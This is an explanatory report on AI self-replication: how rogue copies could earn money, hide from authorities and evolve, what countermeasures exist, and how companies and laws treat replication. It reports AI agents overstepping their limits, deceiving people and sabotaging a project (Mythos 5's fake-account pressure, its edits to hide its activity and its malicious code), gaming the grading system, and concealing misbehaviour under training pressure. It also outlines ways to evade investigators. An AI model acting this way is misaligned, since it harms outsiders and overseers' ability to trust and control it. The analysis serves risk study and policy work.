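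Agents have no legal identity, which makes it harder for them to buy large numbers of data-centre processors. Clymer and co-authors thought that agents could use shell companies to get past basic identity checks. Agents could also buy gaming processors from ordinary shops. Clymer and co-authors estimated that gaming processors made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running models.

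These copies need profit to multiply. The largest Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested needed two H100 processors, which cost $120 to $190 a day at the prices they reported. A copy that earns less than its rent will eventually lose its machine, and one that earns twice its rent can pay for a second copy. If the copies spent all their income on rent, $100 million a year would support about 1,400 to 2,300 copies of that model. To earn that much, they would have to take business from human criminals, who also have AI, and their fraud would have to keep working as banks and companies learned to recognise it.

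To evade the authorities, the agents might spread across many small, hidden groups of computers. After speaking to experts, Clymer and co-authors concluded that agents that used known anonymity techniques competently could probably hide most of these groups. The argument is strongest if each group has its own money and security arrangements, so that finding one does not expose the rest. If investigators had a 95 per cent chance of finding each of 100 independent groups, they would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of finding them all. For similar reasons, human insurgencies and hacker networks have survived large efforts to destroy them.

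Copies of one model might not achieve that independence, since they would tend to make the same mistakes, and a mistake that exposed one group could help investigators find others. The authorities also would not have to find every group to stop the growth. They could freeze payments, or require sellers to record where powerful processors go, much as governments track material for nuclear weapons. Buying processors would become harder as officials grew more worried.

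METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication, which is a weaker claim than predicting that it will happen. A population of agents that survives by fraud would be a serious crime problem, but it would need much greater abilities or resources to threaten governments.

### Extreme measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), considers what the United States could do if an AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. It covers only measures that might have a global effect and that one country could conceivably take alone at short notice. It leaves out local steps such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would be preferable wherever the targets are known.

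The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy attached electronics. A strong pulse would cover about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. The effect on computers is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be better protected than homes and hospitals. The pulse might also wreck the power grids that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for using this option could ever be met.

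Shutting down the internet would cause less physical damage but would still disrupt finance, public safety and much else. It could slow the copies and make it harder for them to coordinate. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- *Withdrawing routes.* The largest network operators tell other networks where to send traffic. If nearly all of them withdrew that information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up routes of its own.
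- *Disabling the domain name system*, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Stored records would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- *Disconnecting cables and exchange points*, the buildings where networks meet. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

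In the growth model, an internet shutdown lowers *b*, the rate of new copies, but leaves existing copies running. People would have to remove those by other means and organise the work without the internet. In a partial shutdown, short instructions could still reach existing copies, and the copies might even have an advantage if they needed less bandwidth than the people hunting them.

Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would enter infected machines and delete the rogue AI. Jack Clark similarly suggests in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that people may need to release agents that act as white blood cells for the internet.

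Something like this happened in 2003, when an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm that entered Windows machines, deleted another worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one belonging to the US Navy. A hunter/killer AI could do more damage, because it would need great freedom to compete with a capable opponent, and that freedom would make it harder to control. Its owners could give it an important advantage by running it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would be limited to the computing power it could steal. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative.

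Vermeer doesn't think any of the options is reliable, and therefore stresses prevention and advance planning with other countries. The analysis covers only measures that one country could take alone, which makes the outlook seem somewhat bleaker than it is. Many governments and companies acting together could patch devices and cut off infected networks with far less damage. That would require preparation, and another RAND project suggests that little has been done.

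*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played senior American officials during a massive cyberattack. They did not know who was responsible until the second half, set about a week later, when they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading around the world. Many participants thought that current capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They said that the United States had no plan for finding, tracking and shutting down infected systems, and they wanted one.

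The exercise is poor evidence about how likely such an outbreak is, because the organisers wrote the spread into the scenario. It is better evidence about what could delay a response. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so they needed to know who was responsible before acting. If the copies doubled every three days, there would be about five times as many after a week spent finding out.

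### What favours each side

The scarcity of suitable processors would help defenders most. Guan and colleagues write that their worm has no single point of control that could be removed to stop it, but only 5 of the 33 machines in their network were designated as having graphics processors. Disabling those five would have left the copies on the other machines with nothing to run the model. The main experiments did not test this weakness, because a shared pool of processors ran the model for every copy. In a separate trial with real processors attached, the worm set up its model and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

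Defenders could find the machines that run the model by tracing the requests the worm's other installations send them, or by spotting the transfer of the model's weights, which is conspicuous. But the Toronto test network had no active defences, so nobody knows how long the worm would have lasted against a competent security team.

A replicator made of household devices would need no such processors, but it would have little computing power for its size. At the speed Zhou and Freeman measured, a million television boxes would produce about 26,000 tokens a second, enough to serve about 500 people at once at ordinary chatbot speed. Each group of boxes sharing a model would also react slowly, a serious handicap against defenders who can change a network's settings in minutes. Defenders can also use AI at full speed, with the owners' permission. Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm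 to find and patch weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

But permission is often hard to get. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed a spying program called PlugX from about 4,200 computers by sending it a self-delete command already in its code. A court had approved the operation, which covered only computers in the United States. An AI worm might have no such command, and its copies would be spread across countries that do not trust one another with access to their machines. In the model, if defenders removed 40 per cent of copies a day in most of the world but only 5 per cent a day in one country, the copies there would keep doubling about every four days and could reinfect the rest of the world.

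Cheap devices cause a similar problem within every country. Many never receive security updates, and some of their manufacturers have gone out of business. The owner of an infected television box has little reason to replace it while it still works. Internet providers could disconnect infected devices, but they would have to identify them correctly and deal with angry customers.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum essay, favours strengthening the world's defences over relying on confinement at the source. It argues mainly that defences good enough to stop a hostile AI would work regardless of who built or released it, so they would also protect people from criminals and open-weight models. Removing copies gives no lasting protection if the weights are public, because anyone can download them again after the last infected machine has been cleaned and start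 a new outbreak using a different way in.

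## Would an AI that cannot copy itself be safe?

People who could reliably stop an AI from copying itself would know where it was running and could switch it off. They would also decide which AI systems multiplied, and therefore which traits became common. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how much safer this control over reproduction would make AI.

### Livestock and wild animals

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some traits lead to more offspring than others. Exact copies of one model do not evolve, because they have no differences for selection to act on. Differences appear when someone retrains a copy, when an agent modifies itself, or when copies inherit different notes. If nobody controls the copying, the variants that copy themselves fastest become the most common, even if no AI intends this.

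In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, they accept that breeder-like control makes AI less likely to dominate people or outcompete them for resources. Without such control, AI could evolve quickly. A language model might identify the abilities it needed to survive and then find code that supplied them, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

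Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, mention that regulators might control replication, control heredity, or change what selection favours. They object that regulators would first need a way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to justify such controls.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will shape AI even if people do all the copying. In one hypothetical example, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. Agents with the looser instruction have more options and generally do better, so competing companies adopt them, and they spread without having to reproduce themselves. Hendrycks therefore proposes remedies beyond limiting copying, namely careful design of agents' motivations, constraints on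 their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich criticise this argument in *The Selfish Machine*, though they agree that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision. Müller and colleagues describe AI breeding methods that Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, classes as domestication, because people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives dogs as an encouraging example, because people usually kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least do not breed from it. But the article concedes that domestication serves the breeder's desires, and that some breeders have selected dogs for aggression towards other animals.

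What AI companies and their customers want is therefore crucial. A breeder of savage dogs risks being attacked by them, but an AI company can profit from a product that harms strangers. Unless the law makes the company pay for that harm, it has little reason to stop making copies. Breeders also get traits nobody wanted. For example, farmers selected chickens for fast growth and got birds whose legs and hearts often fail.

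Users also exert selection on AI models. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people excessively. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Controlling every copy of the model did not prevent the fault, but it let OpenAI correct it easily by withdrawing the version within days.

Müller and colleagues argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong even under human control. Testers of a complex AI can judge only its behaviour, and tests may never trigger a rare catastrophic failure. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million jobs, testers would need to see it complete about three million typical jobs without a failure.

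Boudry also thinks that Müller and colleagues overstate how close a dangerous Darwinian regime is. They respond by citing the replication experiments at Fudan and Palisade and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry is probably right about the present, since the Palisade agents were told to copy themselves and neither experiment involved competition within a varied population. The precautionary principle still supports limits on copying closed models, because many of those limits cost little.

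### When does a penalty on copying favour good behaviour?

An AI may only appear to have the trait its breeders want, a problem that dog breeders mostly don't have. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, include this possibility in a mathematical model. In the model, an *aligned* AI uses some of its resources to help people, while a *self-directed* one uses all of them to replicate itself. People evaluate the AIs and restrict the replication of those they judge self-directed, for example by withholding computing power.

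Let m be the number of offspring an AI has before any losses. The penalty π is the fraction of offspring an AI loses if people judge it to be self-directed, and ε is the probability that they judge wrongly. An AI also loses a fraction c of its offspring by helping people, d by pretending to help, and x by escaping from human control. The table gives each type's offspring as a fraction of m. The last three columns use Lo and Zhao's example values: c = 0.10, ε = 0.10, d = 0.15 and x = 0.20.

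| Type | Behaviour | Offspring ÷ m | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Serves only its own replication | 1 − (1 − ε)π | **0.910** | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliance | Helps people | (1 − c)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | **0.873** | 0.819 |
| Display | Pretends to help | 1 − d | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.850** |
| Escape | Replicates outside human control | 1 − x | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

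The type with the most offspring (in bold) eventually dominates. Compliance does better than self-direction if

π > c / (1 − 2ε + cε)

and better than both display and escape if

π < (the smaller of d and x, minus c) / (ε(1 − c))

In the example, compliant AIs leave the most offspring when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. With a weaker penalty, self-directed AIs leave more. With a much stronger one, pretenders do better, because evaluators wrongly punish a tenth of the compliant AIs. At a penalty of 0.9, compliant AIs lose 9 per cent of their offspring to these mistakes, in addition to what they lose by helping, while pretenders lose 15 per cent whatever the penalty, because they are never punished.

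The formulas also show how containment and evaluation depend on each other. If security is poor and the cost of escape is only 0.12, penalties up to about 0.22 favour compliance and stronger ones favour escape. Better containment would raise the cost of escape and restore the upper limit of 0.556. Once the cost of escape exceeds the cost of pretending, further security does not encourage compliance, because an AI can avoid the penalty more easily by pretending. Better evaluation then helps more. If evaluators made mistakes in fewer than about 5.6 per cent of cases, even a penalty of 1, which stops all copying by AIs that fail the evaluation, would favour compliance. If the cost of pretending is lower than the cost of helping, no penalty favours real alignment.

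Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 training experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

Good behaviour may also fade once the penalties end. Suppose helping reduces an AI's number of offspring by 5 per cent, people do nothing to favour helpful AIs, and 50 generations of AI pass in one human generation. The ratio of fully aligned to self-directed AIs then falls to 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, of its starting value. Lo and Zhao conclude that people must keep giving helpful systems an advantage, for instance by restoring them first after a failure.

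In the model, AIs that share weights may all fail together, and someone has to restart them. If only people can do that, a decline in the human population eventually reduces the number of AIs too. Under the model's assumptions, the human population then never dies out, though it may still decline severely. If AIs can restore themselves, as a self-replicating system might, their numbers can keep growing while people die out. In one such case, humans secured lasting growth within ten human generations in only 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations. Preventing self-replication would therefore be valuable in this model, even though it doesn't make the AIs helpful.

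Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody has measured how much a real AI would lose by pretending, and a real AI may not fit a single type, since it might comply when observed and misbehave otherwise.

### One model and one software project

An AI can cause a lot of trouble without copying itself. In a hacking exercise run by the British AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise by seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

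The most serious sequence began with a proposed change to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, then used its fake accounts to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also sent people files containing malicious code for them or their AI coding tools to run. The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code took the normal precaution of opening it in an isolated environment.

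On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour, but the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July. AISI found no resulting harm but says the margin was narrow in several cases.

The exercise was partly to blame. In a number of runs, a configuration mistake made the agent believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. However, it behaved the same way in some runs where it had the correct instructions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later tested in simulation whether an explicit instruction would stop it. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include an instruction not to attack and 16 indications that the maintainer and the internet were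 real. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A ban on self-replication would not have applied to this attack, because the model's weights stayed where they were. AISI stresses that the agent never tried to break out of its isolated environment. A limit on outgoing data would not have helped either, because a few lines of malicious code are tiny compared with the model's weights. Blocking internet access would have prevented the attack, but many companies use AI agents to propose changes to shared code.

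One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them.

Malicious code can also spread far beyond the AI that wrote it when other programmers install it themselves. Anthropic reports that, in a separate incident, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the library from which most Python software is installed. People have done similar things over longer periods. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to hand over more control. Jia Tan then hid a back door in the program, which an engineer discovered in 2024 only because logins were taking half a second too long.

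### Thousands of copies with permission

An AI doesn't have to copy itself to become numerous. Lo and Zhao recount that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Ten thousand agents do as much work in a day as one agent does in about 27 years.

Supervision is difficult at this scale. If each agent wrote a thousand words an hour, about 670 people would have to read without a break to keep up. The developer can use other AI models as monitors, but these may share the agents' blind spots.

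Some large groups of authorised agents have misbehaved. Lo and Zhao describe a test at OpenAI in 2026 in which about 1,200 agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, the public library of models. OpenAI had started these agents itself, so a rule against unauthorised copying would have permitted all of them.

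The owner of authorised copies can shut them all down at once, but only after noticing the harm and deciding to act. A company might hesitate to switch off agents that manage a hospital's appointments or bring in most of its revenue.

### Customers and readers

An AI that cannot copy itself can also do harm by following its instructions. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers needed only accounts to use Claude, and Anthropic closed those accounts once it had identified them.

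Some crimes would require very little use of an AI. If a model gave someone the missing step in making a dangerous virus, that person would still know it after their account was closed. The virus could then spread from person to person, even though the AI had never left its data centre.

An AI can also give harmful advice when no criminal is involved. In 2025 doctors in the United States reported that a 60-year-old man had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors could not see his conversation, so nobody knows exactly what the chatbot told him. But a central service with hundreds of millions of users can repeat the same mistake very often.

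### Replicas that intend no damage

The reverse case is a system that copies itself freely but has no harmful purpose. The Morris worm of 1988 was close to this, since it deleted nothing. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed itself even if the machine reported one, in case administrators had set their machines to report a copy falsely. Copies accumulated until many machines were too slow to use.

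A benign AI would presumably avoid that mistake, but its replicas would still take up other people's processors, memory and electricity. At the rental prices that Air and colleagues reported, a thousand replicas of the largest Qwen model they tested would use $120,000 to $190,000 of processor time a day. Owners would also have to investigate every infection, since they could not tell from outside that the AI was benign.

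Such a population might not stay harmless either. A replica that changed itself or its notes to use a little more of each machine's resources, or to hide a little better, would tend to leave more copies than the others. People would not control reproduction, so they could not use it to reverse the trend. Exact copying would slow this evolution, and a system that checked its weights and instructions against the originals might prevent it for a long time.

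A thoroughly well-behaved AI would not copy itself without authorisation, because it would respect other people's property. But an AI that cannot copy itself may still behave badly.

### Which harms would remain?

Preventing copies and cutting off the internet are both forms of containment, but they protect against different harms. The table assumes that a closed model's developer holds the only copies of its weights and that the barriers work.

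| Harm | Preventing copies | Cutting off the internet as well |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas that survive a shutdown | Ends it | Ends it |
| Replicas that use up other people's machines | Ends it | Ends it |
| Evolution outside human control | Ends it | Ends it |
| Break-ins and sabotage by an agent | Limits it, because the owner can stop the agent | Nearly ends it |
| Crime by customers | Limits it, because the developer can close accounts | Limits it further, because customers must carry out the crime themselves |
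| Harmful advice | No effect until someone notices and the developer corrects the model | The same |
| Companies copying AI that sells well but does damage | No effect | No effect |

Containing replication stops harms that are among the hardest to reverse. That is a strong reason to pursue it, even though most of the damage described above came from systems that never copied themselves. Cutting an AI off from the internet protects against more harms, but customers pay for agents that write shared code, send messages and buy things. Developers will probably leave those agents connected, so protection against sabotage will continue to depend on monitoring and on how the agents behave.

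## How have AI companies and governments treated self-replication?

Self-replication first appeared in AI policy in 2017, in a principle for researchers, and by the end of 2023 two leading companies had promised to restrict any model that could replicate itself. Both have since dropped or weakened those promises. Some government rules now mention replication, but none of those described below forbids it outright.

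### Principles and red lines

In January 2017, researchers meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on 23 principles for AI. Under the twenty-second, systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution the next year. Read literally, the twenty-second principle covers only systems *designed* to replicate. As far as anyone knows, nobody designed the Qwen models to copy themselves. They can do it because they are good at general computer work.

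In March 2024, participants in the second International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing issued a statement on red lines for AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. One red line is that no AI should be "able to copy or improve itself" unless people have expressly agreed to it and help with it. The line covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

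The word "able" makes this line much stricter than a ban on unauthorised copying. A model that can copy itself without help has crossed it, even if it has only done so on request. By this standard, Qwen3.6-27B crossed the line in 2026, when it copied itself across four countries with no human help after the first instruction. If the line covers only unauthorised copying, there was no breach, because the researchers had approved it. The strict reading is more useful to testers, who can measure an ability before anyone misuses it, but it would forbid many capable open-weight agents that people use for harmless work.

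To enforce their red lines, the Beijing participants also suggested that each government register models and training runs above a certain size or ability. Countries would have access to global markets only if an international audit found their rules good enough. A later appeal, Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, asks developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines.

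The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline they are very unlikely to meet. More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations have signed it, including Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 later directed the copying in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. The call doesn't mention self-replication, but its organisers give it as an example in their FAQ, where they suggest prohibiting systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. They add that the campaign endorses no particular line.

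Critics of the call objected that narrow bans would not hold back an AI that surpassed people as far as people surpass animals. Such an AI could presumably find a harmful course of action that no ban had anticipated, so these critics would rather set the red line at superintelligence itself. A defender can reply that red lines bind developers, and that a developer who respected one on self-improvement might never build such an AI. This reply is weaker for replication, because a model can copy itself while far from superintelligent, and a developer could build a superintelligence that has no access to its own weights. A ban on replication therefore can't replace a limit on superintelligence, though it could still help with the much weaker systems that exist now.

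Other critics saw no clear line in replication, since models get better at the tests year by year. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers, answered that the exact wording is finicky and has to come from a dedicated negotiation. That is reasonable for a campaign, but it leaves the hardest points to the negotiators, including how reliable a model must be before it counts as able to replicate.

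### What the companies promised, and what they changed

The call's organisers cite company safety policies as evidence that red lines on AI behaviour are already in operation, but those policies had been moving away from treating replication as a red line.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) named "autonomy and replication" as one of two general sources of catastrophic risk. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on those that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. A model would reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate in the laboratory. Anthropic planned to test this with tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and would reach the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

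Anthropic promised to pause training if a model got that result, unless the company already had the security required for level 3, which was meant to make it unlikely that anyone but a state could steal the model's weights. If a model unexpectedly passed the next level during training, the company would lock down the model's weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also guessed that level 4 would include models that could replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop them.

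In October 2024 Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, replacing the replication threshold with a "checkpoint", defined as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not by itself require stronger safeguards. The policy mentioned autonomous replication only in brackets, as an example of another ability that might deserve similar attention. The revision also added a threshold for AI that can do AI research.

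A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, complained that the company had not explained the change, but Anthropic's changelog gives a brief reason. The company had chosen replication partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and it now believed these abilities, at the levels it first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". It did not describe the evidence that had changed its mind.

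Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, has four thresholds, none of which mentions replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one concerns AI that could automate or greatly speed up research. Anthropic also gave up its general promise to pause, and now commits to delaying development only in certain situations, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors or if they all have strong safeguards.

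Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy because tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. None of these reasons is specific to replication, although the first would apply to it. Anthropic's online version history (2026) describes three further revisions up to May 2026 without mentioning a new replication threshold. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

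OpenAI's first policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), was stricter on paper. A model posed a "critical" risk if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction", or if it could steal its own weights despite the security in place at the time. Under the policy, OpenAI would not develop a model further while its risk remained critical after safeguards.

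The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), separates "tracked" categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, from "research" categories, which OpenAI only studies. It moved autonomous replication and adaptation to the research list in April 2025, because its account of how replication would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough. To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria:

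- There is a plausible path to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm was not already possible with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Severity is probably the hardest criterion for replication to meet, since copying alone kills nobody. Measurement is a less convincing obstacle, because the British AI Security Institute published its 86 replication tasks in the same month. OpenAI's research category also excludes replication that relies on abilities it tracks in other categories. A model that spreads by breaking into computers would therefore come under cybersecurity, where OpenAI must still halt development of a model with critical ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI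 announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical ability in Astra, a forthcoming model.

Google DeepMind followed a similar course. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, included a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version no longer included it.

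The companies relaxed their rules while models were getting much better at the British institute's replication tests. Claude Opus 4.6, which later installed working copies of another model in most of the Palisade runs, came out in the same month as Anthropic's version 3.0. The dates alone can't show that the companies removed a limit they were about to hit. Anthropic had adopted its level 3 safeguards by May 2025 because of biological and chemical weapons, and it has promised to maintain or improve them. So by 2026 the original replication threshold would have required little more of Anthropic, apart from the work on level 4.

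Anthropic's worries also seem to have moved from escape to sabotage. When it narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it said the dangers it expected from AI able to do AI research generally depended on AI systems acting against the company from inside, not on stolen weights. But a company can worry about sabotage and still keep a threshold for replication. When Anthropic removed its threshold, outsiders lost a public test they could have held the company to.

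### What the law requires

Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks that deserve attention. Recitals are explanatory text at the front of a law that helps courts interpret it but imposes no duties, and the Act does not list self-replication as a prohibited practice. The duties are in Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

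The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives those developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that adopt it must assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the code lists self-replication as one possible source of that risk. They must also protect against models stealing their own weights and report any such theft within five days. However, they set their own limits on acceptable risk, subject to scrutiny by the EU's AI Office.

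California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and doesn't mention replication. It covers the risk that a model will evade its developer's or user's control, but only if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Developers must report stolen weights if the theft leads to death or injury. So a developer might not have to report a model that copied itself onto a stranger's server and did nothing else, unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

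New York's legislature passed a broader bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Under the bill, developers would have to report certain incidents, including the "escape" of a model's weights, if the incidents showed an increased risk of critical harm. The legislature and governor then agreed on amendments that brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027.

The Chinese standards body TC260 listed self-replication among the future risks of uncontrolled AI in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, alongside AI acquiring resources and seeking power. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a later TC260 text that describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI, including recursive self-improvement. Both TC260 documents are guidance and carry no penalties.

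The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary too. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. None of these reported commitments is specific to replication, though the standards could cover it.

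The table compares the main rules, including the two company policies in their original form.

| Rule | Who must detect a breach? | What follows? | Does it reach open-weight models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Developers, who must show beforehand that there will be none | Loss of market access, if governments adopt the proposal | Yes, in principle |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic | A pause in training until safeguards are ready | Only Anthropic's own models |
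| OpenAI's policy, 2023 | OpenAI | No further development until the risk falls | Only OpenAI's own models |
| EU AI Act and code | The developer; the AI Office can also investigate | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model | Yes, if the model is powerful enough |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, usually within 15 days; the public can also report incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Yes, above a size limit |
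| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | Yes, above a size limit |
| Chinese framework, 2024 | Nobody in particular | No penalty | Yes, as advice |

The American fines are for failing to publish safety plans, follow them or report an incident, not for the copying itself. Relying on developers to detect breaches makes sense for closed models, since only the developer can see what happens on its own machines, but little sense for open-weight models, which other people run on computers the developer can't see.

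The size limits also exclude many of the models that matter most. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the limit in California is 10^26. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with 27 billion weights would reach the European limit of 10^25 calculations if it were trained on about 62 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion. If it used a similar amount for Qwen3.6-27B, that model falls below the European limit and far below the Californian one. The European Commission can designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk, but a withdrawal order would not delete copies people had already downloaded.

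Older laws against hacking reach further. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would apply to anyone who deliberately released an AI worm today, whatever the size of its model and whoever had published the weights. Robert Morris, who released the worm of 1988, was the first person convicted by a jury under the act, and received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000. Victims and the police would still have to detect the crime and find a person to charge. The offence would be the break-in, so the law would not cover a replica that paid honestly for a rented server.
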